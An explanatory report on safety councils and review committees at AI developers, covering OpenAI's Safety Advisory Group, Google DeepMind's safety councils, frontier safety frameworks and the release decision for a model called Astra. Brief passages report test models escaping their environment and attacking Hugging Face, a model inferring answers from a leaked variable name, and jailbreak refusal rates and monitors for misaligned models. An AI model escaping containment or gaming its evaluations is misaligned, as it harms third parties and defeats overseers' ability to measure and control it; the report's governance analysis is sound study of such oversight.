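# Internal safety councils and review committees at AI developers

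## What a safety council is

A safety council is a standing group inside an AI company that judges whether the company's models, projects and safety plans are safe enough to go ahead. Some companies call it a committee, advisory group or review forum. Most members also hold another job in the company, such as in research, security, policy, law or product management. The main examples are the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) and AGI Safety Council (ASC) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

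### The decision to release Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to release Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity ability in Astra. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

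OpenAI was already dealing with a separate incident, in which models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical level and that the model's protections were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

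The engineers who test a model could make such a decision, since they know most about what it can do. A company could also leave it to a designated executive, a committee that weighs the engineers' results, the chief executive, or the board of directors. OpenAI's August and September announcements used the word "we" for whoever made the decisions. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out in mid-August that the company had not said who decided to slow Astra down. OpenAI was clearer about the release. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, the SAG made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership determined that the protections were sufficient.

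### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

The people who made that decision worked from a safety framework, a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what protections a model needs. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind has a counterpart, the Frontier Safety Framework, which its *Frontier Safety* describes as "a set of protocols". Both documents deal with extreme harm. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other policies.

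A safety committee mostly applies rules that its own company wrote and can rewrite. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published between the first warning about Astra and its release, announced that the company would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Governments have also begun to set requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while keeping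 the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that, once a model reaches it, calls for stated protections. OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the power of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate protections in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and needs protections even while it is in development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

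- it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention (a zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about);
- it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Google DeepMind has similar thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) defines them as points at which a model's abilities could pose severe risks if nobody mitigated them.

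Test scores alone do not show whether a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI's system card for Astra illustrates. Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, well below the expert baseline of 80%. But it had declined to answer many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted those refusals as correct. Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning levels on three of the four tests for the High biological threshold, though the company thought two of those three might have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High.

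The cybersecurity evidence was also mixed. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts gave the model a widely used browser to attack. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual defences, and after 12 more hours it had one that worked on the official release. OpenAI had to weigh these results against each other and decided on a rating of Critical.

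A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or scale of harm from a model. OpenAI distinguishes safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm by acting on its own against its developers' intentions. Astra has both kinds. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, restricted its most advanced cybersecurity functions to vetted users, and added automatic monitors that can stop the model when it appears to be doing something unauthorised.

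Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company has applied its safeguards. OpenAI reported that in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the remaining 8.5%. The monitors also have limits, because they run alongside the model's work and a harmful action can happen before they intervene. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so someone has to decide what counts as sufficient. Its framework assigns that assessment to the SAG and the final decision to leadership.

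Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, with or without a public release. For example, OpenAI's staff used Astra to write code before customers could use it. A model can do damage at this stage or earlier, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI therefore required Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use, and at first restricted who could work with it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, deals separately with research, internal deployment and external deployment.

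OpenAI has also argued for review at an earlier point. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and conceded that such arguments would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

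### Three tests for a standing committee

People use the term "safety council" loosely, so this report defines it more strictly, as a standing committee that meets three criteria.

To pass the remit test, a body must have a lasting job. A group that investigates one incident and then dissolves fails. The test matters because executives have less room to choose reviewers who will like a disputed model if the reviewers and their rules are in place before it arrives. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* calls the RSC a "longstanding internal review group", which is enough for the RSC to pass.

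A council meets the membership test if its members are employees from several departments. A release decision depends on facts that no single department has. Researchers know how the model behaves, security staff know whether thieves could steal it, and product staff know what a delay would cost. OpenAI describes the SAG as an "internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders". The RSC's two co-chairs are Google DeepMind's chief operating officer and its vice president for responsibility.

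A body meets the judgement test if its main product is a judgement on work that other people have done. The SAG receives one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards, and it can ask for more evidence, but its main product is a finding and a recommendation.

None of the tests concerns power. OpenAI's leadership can reject what the SAG recommends, and the SAG is a standing committee all the same.

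This definition is narrower than the usual one for an "ethics board". *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This covers groups of employees and groups of outsiders, and the paper's examples range from a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leadership to a board that rules on Facebook posts. That breadth suits a study of design options but is less useful for working out what happens when employees review their colleagues' models, because outsiders are in a different position.

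### Teams, officers, boards and outside councils

A safety team consists of people whose regular job is safety work, such as testing models and building safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness team, for example, assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. A team like this can have a lasting remit, but it fails the membership test because it is itself a department, and the judgement test because it mainly produces evidence and safeguards.

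Press coverage sometimes blurs the difference between a safety committee and the team that supplies its evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. OpenAI denied it, telling TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW's article described the team as having "owned that call" when a model reached a critical threshold, but under the 2025 framework the SAG determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. If OpenAI did break up the team, the SAG could have continued without it but would have needed other people to supply the evidence.

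A single responsible officer is one executive who answers for how a company handles risk. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a chief risk officer who serves as a "single point of accountability". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a responsible scaling officer, who oversees its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The post passes the remit test because it outlasts any one model, and it can pass the judgement test because an officer can review other people's work, as a committee can. It fails the membership test, which requires a group from several departments.

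A board committee is made up of company directors, who supervise the executives. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees leadership's decisions on the SAG's recommendations. The SSC passes the remit and judgement tests but fails the membership test, because its members serve as directors, not as representatives of departments.

An outside advisory council brings in people who work elsewhere. A short Bloomberg report, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), described the company's plan for a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners. By September 2026, the council had also given feedback on OpenAI's scenarios for biological attacks. It passes the remit test because it has a continuing role, but it fails the membership test. Based on the published descriptions, it also fails the judgement test, since it mainly supplies expertise to OpenAI's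 teams.

Such councils have sometimes ended abruptly. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

Meta's Oversight Board is also an outside body, but it has more power than an advisory council because, as Schuett and colleagues note, it makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. It passes the remit and judgement tests but fails the membership test. It also rules on posts, not on whether Meta should release an AI model, so it is a useful comparison for questions of power but not an example of a safety council.

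Two Google bodies are harder to classify. The first is Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which, according to Google, "approves model releases". It meets the remit and judgement tests, but Google's report does not name its members or their departments, so it is unclear whether it meets the membership test. If its members come from several departments, the forum is a standing committee with more formal power than the SAG.

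The other is the AGI Futures Council, which is easy to confuse with the AGI Safety Council. Its members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. It has a lasting remit, but it only partly meets the membership test because some of its members are directors. It fails the judgement test because its task is to advise on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, not to review particular pieces of work.

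| Company | Body | Form | Type of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Standing committee | Recommends safeguards and whether to deploy; leadership decides |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Board committee | Oversees leadership's decisions |
| OpenAI | Frontier Risk Council | Outside advisory council | Gives expert advice |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) | Standing committee | Evaluates projects against Google's AI Principles and advises teams |
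| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council (ASC) | Standing committee | Recommends measures against extreme risks from AGI |
| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | Review forum, membership unclear | Approves model releases |
| Google and Alphabet | AGI Futures Council | Mixed council of managers and directors | Advises on long-term questions about AGI |
| Anthropic | Responsible scaling officer | Single officer | Oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy |
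| Meta | Oversight Board | Outside body | Makes binding rulings on content |

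## Google DeepMind's two safety councils

Google DeepMind's two councils, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) and the AGI Safety Council (ASC), mainly give advice. In February 2025 the company also listed them among the bodies that would approve its response to a dangerous model, but it dropped that provision from its safety framework that September.

### The Institutional Review Committee

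The RSC appears to continue an older body, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee (IRC). *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes the IRC as a committee that met every two weeks to evaluate the company's projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, engineers, ethicists, and specialists in safety, security and policy. They could suggest that a team change or slow down its research, propose ways to spread the benefits more widely, or call for outside advice.

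By October 2023 the company was using the new name. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a letter answering questions from the British government, stated that the RSC had held regular review meetings for more than five years. Those years include the period when the IRC met. The two bodies also had similar tasks and rotating members, so the company most likely renamed the committee, perhaps with some changes. Neither document confirms this.

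The IRC's job was to put DeepMind's own Operating Principles into practice, while the RSC directly applies Google's AI Principles, a public statement of what Google wants its AI to achieve and avoid. The company called the Operating Principles consistent with the AI Principles.

### How the committee handled AlphaFold

The best-documented review by either body concerns AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. While preparing for a 2020 protein-prediction contest, DeepMind realised that AlphaFold might solve a 50-year-old problem in biology. The company then had to decide what to release and to whom. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, it asked how AlphaFold could speed up biological research, what unintended consequences it might have, and how to share it responsibly.

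DeepMind lacked expertise in many of the areas these questions involved, so it consulted more than 30 leading figures in fields such as biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. Their advice concerned three parts of the plan.

- **Access.** DeepMind began cautiously, because someone might use AlphaFold to cause harm by accident or on purpose. The consultations persuaded the company that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, since many practical barriers would remain. Many of the experts argued for free and widespread access.
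- **Uncertain predictions.** DeepMind had considered leaving out predictions in which AlphaFold had low confidence. The experts persuaded it to keep them and advised it on how to present the uncertainty. Experimental biologists explained that they needed a reliable measure of confidence for each part of a structure, so that they could tell when to trust a prediction and when to use another method.
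- **Neglected fields.** The experts warned that AlphaFold could widen existing gaps in research funding. They urged DeepMind to offer practical help to groups working on problems such as neglected tropical diseases.

The IRC then endorsed a set of releases based on this advice. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* and made the code public. It also built a free database with EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a public research body, and labelled the high-confidence and low-confidence parts of each structure. The first version held more than 350,000 predicted structures, including those for all human proteins, according to EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures*. By September 2022 it held over 200 million. DeepMind also partnered with groups studying neglected diseases, including one working on Chagas disease and leishmaniasis.

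The clearest change to the plan was the decision to keep the uncertain predictions, so DeepMind released more than it had first considered. The case shows that a review process can improve a release, but it is weak evidence that the committee could restrain one. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, who were writing about their own company's success, credited the outside experts with changing the company's mind and the IRC with endorsing the result. They described no disagreement inside the committee and no proposal that it rejected. Lila Ibrahim, a co-author, later appeared as co-chair of the RSC.

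Other Google DeepMind projects may have received much less outside consultation than AlphaFold, because the company considered AlphaFold more complex than most of its research projects. The company did repeat the approach for AlphaFold's successor. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) based its assessment of that model's benefits partly on consultations with a broad group of experts.

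### What the RSC reads and recommends

The RSC evaluates Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations. It can review early research projects and collaborations with other institutions, as well as releases of large models. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) named the council's co-chairs as Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, then senior director of responsibility.

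In its 2023 letter, Google DeepMind explained how a model reached the council. The Responsible Development and Innovation team first worked with researchers to find out whether a model they wanted to build or update posed ethical or safety risks. If it did, the team and the model's developers wrote an Ethics and Safety Assessment together. It described the model's specific risks and benefits, how they might arise, and what the developers planned to do about them. The team and the developers updated the assessment as work on the model progressed, often with help from dedicated research or outside experts.

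The council also used test results. At the time, tests of the company's released language models concentrated on harmful content and fairness. The company was still developing tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. To inform the company's governance bodies, dedicated internal teams did some testing separately from the developers, using simulated attacks and held-out evaluations, which are tests kept from the people building the model. This testing gave the council a partial check on the assessment, which the model's developers had helped to write.

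After considering the assessment and the tests, the RSC recommended whether the company should continue to develop or deploy the model. It could also recommend conditions for continuing. While the council was meeting, the developers worked with other teams to put technical and policy safeguards in place. The company gave SynthID, its tool for invisibly watermarking AI-generated content, as an example of a safeguard the RSC had helped bring about. It did not say what the council had asked for or which model had prompted the request.

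Google DeepMind describes the council's work with teams as "advising and partnering". In this role, the council can help a team fix a problem early, when changes are easier to make, but it then judges plans it helped shape. The company did not explain in the letter what happened when a team disagreed with a recommendation.

Google DeepMind's RSC was also only one layer of review. The wider company, Google, had a central team that reviewed the ethics of new AI before launch, and a Responsible AI Council on which senior executives considered novel and high-risk issues.

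### Principles and numerical thresholds

The AI Principles that the RSC applied in 2023 dated from 2018. They set seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial, being accountable to people and testing for safety. They also listed four kinds of technology that Google would not pursue, including technology likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

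To apply a rule like this, reviewers have to compare things that have no common unit. In the AlphaFold case, they had to weigh the value of faster medical research against the chance that someone would misuse a predicted protein structure. Two principles can also conflict, since open access may serve social benefit while caution serves safety. Reviewers can't settle such a conflict with a test score, but they can attach conditions that change the balance, such as clearer labelling or restricted access.

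Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set a numerical threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. Its example was a model that would triple the pace of improvement in AI algorithms if a leading laboratory used it widely. A reviewer would estimate the increase in pace and compare it with the threshold, without considering the model's benefits. The company also aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model.

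With a numerical threshold, a company can commit itself before it knows which model will be affected. Outsiders with the same evidence could also check whether the company had applied the threshold correctly. A principle offers less protection, because a determined executive can usually argue that a project's benefits outweigh its risks. But thresholds cover only the dangers that someone thought to list, while reviewers using broad principles can also respond to unexpected ones.

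Google DeepMind's thresholds have become less numerical. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced the tripling with a substantial acceleration of AI progress, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. *Version 3.0* (2025) removed the figure and referred to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and *Version 3.1* (2026) kept that wording. Someone must now judge how much acceleration is substantial. *Version 3.1* also acknowledged that the company's assessments would often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

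The company must also use judgement after a model crosses a threshold, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under version 3.1, it can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, and whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker protections. It also aims to balance safety with innovation. This decision is much closer to the RSC's work of applying principles than to reading a test score.

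In 2023, Google DeepMind called the choice of an acceptable level of behaviour "a normative decision that needs to be taken in a legitimate way", meaning that evidence about a model cannot by itself determine how much risk people should accept. It also warned that a test can stop being a good measure once developers aim for a particular score. Principles can change too, and Google updated its AI Principles in 2025, according to its February 2026 progress report.

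### The AGI Safety Council

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, has led the AGI Safety Council (ASC). The council existed by September 2024, when the company's head of product policy and partnerships described it in a presentation (Belias, 2024). Dragan, Legg and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the ASC "analyzes AGI risk and best practices" and recommends safety measures. On its *Responsibility & Safety* web page, the company says the council protects its processes, systems and research against extreme risks from powerful AGI in the future.

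The ASC's subject is narrower than the RSC's, but its work can extend over a longer period. The ASC might consider how to supervise a system that can deceive its supervisors, even if no current product can do this. It would not normally consider whether a new image generator treats different groups fairly, which the RSC might review. Legg's co-authored article on the kind of problems the ASC considers identifies misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks as the main dangers of AGI, and focuses mostly on the first two. It discusses defences such as restricting access to dangerous abilities and using one AI system to monitor another.

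According to Dragan and colleagues, the two councils work together to evaluate AGI research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles and advise the teams responsible. An AGI project could therefore receive both an assessment of extreme risk and a broader ethical review. The company has not explained how it divides the work between them, or what happens if they reach different conclusions.

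The two councils have also relied on some of the same staff. In a job advertisement, *AGI Safety Manager*, Google DeepMind sought someone to manage the ASC's operation and assess AGI-related projects. The post was in the Responsible Development and Innovation team, which also helped write the assessments that the RSC read. Sharing a team makes it easier to pass information between the councils, but it also means that both may depend on the same people's view of a project.

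Much less is public about the ASC's work than about the IRC's. Google DeepMind has described the ASC's purpose only a few sentences at a time, and it has not published an example of an ASC recommendation and its effect, as it did for the IRC with AlphaFold. The provisions of the Frontier Safety Framework are the best evidence that the ASC has any formal authority.

### The councils in the Frontier Safety Framework

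In 2023, before it had a framework, Google DeepMind was considering giving a strong role to an expert committee. Staff would place each model in a risk category before training, based on its expected abilities, and check during training that its abilities did not exceed what they had expected. After training, they would apply the safeguards for that category. A team that wanted weaker safeguards would have to submit its model to the committee for approval, and the committee would examine the evidence and could adjust the category.

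Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company promised to draw up a response plan whenever a model reached a warning level in its tests, but it did not name a council to approve the plan.

That changed in February 2025 with version 2.0, which set an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level to give the company time to prepare. Once a model reached an alert threshold, staff would assess how close it was to the critical level, consult experts where necessary, and write a response plan. The plan might call for more tests or stronger safeguards. It might also stop deployment or further development until adequate safeguards were available.

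Google DeepMind assigned the review and approval of these plans to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". It gave three examples: the ASC, the RSC and the Google Trust & Compliance Council, a body in the wider company. The two safety councils, whose usual role was advisory, may therefore have been able to approve plans as well. However, the company used "such as" and "and/or" in its list, so it did not commit to using either safety council in any particular case, and a plan could have gone to the Trust & Compliance Council alone.

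The ASC had a firmer role in overseeing the framework as a whole. The company said the council would periodically review how staff were implementing it. The council could find, for example, that a team had tested a model too late or had not carried out a response plan. The company did not say how often the reviews would happen or whether it would publish the findings.

Under Version 2.0, a model that had reached a critical level for misuse also needed approval before general release. Its developers had to produce a safety case, and a governance body had to find it adequate. Google DeepMind (2025) repeated this rule in its announcement of the update but did not identify the body, so neither council had a guaranteed part in the release decision.

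In September 2025 the company removed the names of all three bodies from its framework. Under version 3.0, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether a safety case is adequate, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to the framework and the company's assessment of its own compliance. The framework no longer requires anyone to approve a response plan, but it extends safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can greatly accelerate AI research. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced this extension but did not mention the councils, although the company had named King as co-chair of the RSC five months earlier.

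Version 3.1, the latest listed, dates from April 2026 and introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less than severe risks. This gave the unnamed governance function more to review. That function must now find the residual risk acceptable before the company deploys a model externally at a tracked or critical level, and before certain high-risk internal uses. It can also allow a limited external release, such as to a few trusted testers, without a full capability assessment.

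| Framework version | Who approves the response after an alert? | Who approves the safety evidence before release? | Who reviews the framework's implementation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | No body named | No body named | No body named |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Bodies such as the ASC, the RSC and/or the Google Trust & Compliance Council | An unnamed corporate governance body | The ASC, periodically |
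| 3.0, September 2025 | No approval specified | An unnamed governance function | Unnamed corporate governance bodies |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No approval specified | An unnamed governance function | Unnamed corporate governance bodies |

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework has a new one-paragraph section on governance. In it, Google DeepMind states that it has clearly allocated responsibilities and has legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the update overall but called this section thin, objecting that readers could not tell who was responsible for which decisions, how escalation worked, who could block a deployment, or what happened when internal teams disagreed.

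The councils may have kept their roles even though the framework no longer names them. Google may have wanted to reassign approvals without revising a public document, while the same people continued to give them. It may also have moved the work elsewhere. The GovAI commentary points out that the framework now calls the company "Google" instead of "Google DeepMind". That would fit a shift towards the wider company, though it could equally be a change of drafting style. In either case, outsiders can no longer check whether a named council has done a stated job.

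### The Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council

Google described its governance differently in its February 2026 progress report. It presented the Launch Review forum as the body that approves models and did not name the RSC or the ASC. Applications built on those models go through separate expert risk reviews and, in some cases, their own launch forums. The Gemini model and a new Gemini feature in Chrome could therefore need approval from different groups.

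Google does not say in either document whether the forum is the governance function that judges safety cases under the framework, but it may be, since both have to act before a release. If so, one body decides both whether the safety evidence is good enough and whether a model can launch. Otherwise, the forum presumably needs a favourable finding from someone else before it can approve a model that has crossed a threshold.

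The progress report's main example is Gemini 3. Google tested the model against its critical levels, obtained assessments from outside evaluators and gave the UK AI Security Institute early access. It also published a separate report on why "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". In the progress report, Google did not say who "we" were or mention any advice from the RSC or ASC.

The report presents the AGI Futures Council as a complement to the launch forums. The council makes recommendations to Alphabet's board and management on technical safety and security, ways to spread the benefits of AGI, support for ambitious scientific projects, and international standards. Its safety work therefore overlaps with the ASC's, but its members include Alphabet directors and have more authority over the company's budget and strategy. Google did not say whether the ASC reports to the Futures Council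 or supplies it with evidence.

The simplest explanation for the missing names is that Google wanted to describe only its main decision points, and the RSC and ASC continued as advisers. Google DeepMind's website partly supports this. Its description of the two councils calls King a vice president, but the company was still calling her a senior director in April 2025. The company must have updated the description after that date, so it was still presenting both councils as active. But the page is undated, and it does not show whether the councils kept the approval role they had under version 2.0.

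### After the 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026 Google changed the leadership above both councils. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory and now reports to Pichai. The change came after model delays and several prominent departures, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

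Kavukcuoglu knows the review process well, since he was lead author of the 2022 account of the IRC and AlphaFold. He is now also responsible for the Gemini app and for developing the Gemini models, so he has a direct interest in launching products that a safety council might want to delay. In their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis did not mention the RSC, the ASC, or Ibrahim, King and Legg, who had led them.

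Google did not announce that it was closing either council, and the reorganisation alone is no evidence that it did. But the announcement, the progress report and the current framework leave several basic facts unclear:

- whether both councils still meet, and under the same leaders;
- whether either one can still approve or reject a response plan;
- which body judges safety cases and residual risk under version 3.1;
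- whether the ASC still reviews how the company implements the framework;
- what either council recommended about any version of Gemini.

In early September, Google moved a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). If that group included the Responsible Development and Innovation team, the staff who helped prepare assessments for the RSC and were to run the ASC are no longer part of Google DeepMind, whose models the councils review.

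## How OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews a release in two stages. It first uses a Capabilities Report to decide how dangerous the model's abilities are. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group then uses a Safeguards Report to judge whether the company's protections have reduced the risk enough. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes this procedure in much more detail than Google has given about either of its councils.

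OpenAI has not committed to publishing the two reports, but its system card for GPT-6 Astra covers much of the same material and shows the kind of evidence the SAG has to weigh.

### The Capabilities Report

The SAG's work starts before there is an AI model to review. For each area of danger that OpenAI tracks, its staff write a threat model, which describes specific ways that AI could lead to severe harm, and set matching capability thresholds. The SAG reviews and approves these threat models, so it helps define what counts as dangerous.

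Every model the framework covers then goes through a set of automated tests. OpenAI can't safely test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so it tests related skills, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. For each test, it sets a score in advance, called an indicative threshold. A model that reaches this score may have crossed the capability threshold.

OpenAI tries to measure the most an attacker could get out of the model. Testers use the model's most powerful settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses a request. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

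Staff compile the scores in the Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how the SAG interprets them. For example, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, but OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

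OpenAI responded by building a second test from 20 V8 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. These results were stronger evidence of skill than the perfect score on the first test.

OpenAI retired a test of protein design partly because some unfinished versions of the model had inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that each question had only one right answer. The testers had meant to hide this.

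### Has the model crossed a threshold?

The SAG can respond to the Capabilities Report in three ways:

- It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, and recommend that OpenAI put the corresponding safeguards in place and test them.
- If the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, it can find that the model has not crossed a capability threshold and recommend no further action.
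- It can ask for a "deep dive", which is further research to check what the automated tests seem to show. This might involve experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies, outside evaluators or anything else the SAG requests.

OpenAI wants the finding to reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A high score is therefore a reason to examine a model closely, but it does not determine the finding. The biological results for Astra show how much discretion this allows.

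| Test | Threshold tested | Astra's score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | High | 56% (63%) | 31% |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | High | 41% (45%) | 54% |
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons | High | 63% (90%) | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | High | 48% (63%) | 36% |
| Predicting how well variants of a virus shell package | Critical | 0.53 | 0.60 |
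| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | Critical | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses can enter which cells | Critical | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting how a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | Critical | 12.6 | 9.4 |

The figures in brackets count refusals as correct answers. Astra passed none of the four tests for the Critical threshold, so OpenAI did not rate it above High.

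The thresholds in the last three rows are uncertain. The tests were new, and OpenAI said it was difficult to set an indicative threshold for any of them. It chose preliminary figures after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests also measure danger only indirectly. One uses a well-studied human protein, and another uses viruses that infect bacteria, not people. A reviewer has to judge how much reassurance a low score on such a test provides.

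Outside testing provided more evidence, but it was inconclusive. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested versions of Astra before its release. Astra achieved the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two virology tests. On a test of evading biosecurity screening, it also gave the first answer to receive full credit on both criteria. But SecureBio's experts doubted the efficiency and reliability of the method in that answer, so it was unclear whether the method would work in practice.

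In cybersecurity, OpenAI relied heavily on deep dives. Its experts gave Astra the source code of real software, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but no hints about where to look. Besides its attack on a browser, Astra found several unknown flaws in the core of a well-protected operating system. Within 12 hours, it used one of them to build an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Irregular, the outside security laboratory, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest.

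A model must be able to attack "many" hardened systems to meet the first condition for a Critical rating. OpenAI described two successful attacks in detail, and Irregular saw none against fully hardened targets. The decision therefore depended on judging whether those two attacks, the test scores, and the flaws that Irregular's tests had exposed in browsers, phones and cloud databases together showed a general ability. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

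OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement. The company had asked Astra to find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. Astra scored 78%, below the indicative threshold.

### The Safeguards Report

If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards without waiting for the SAG's finding. Staff identify the plausible ways that the model could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each one, and decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and how well it has to work. They put the results in a Safeguards Report, which should contain:

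- the ways that severe harm could happen, with the safeguards and security controls that address each one;
- evidence of how well those safeguards work;
- an assessment of the residual risk;
- any notable limitations of this information.

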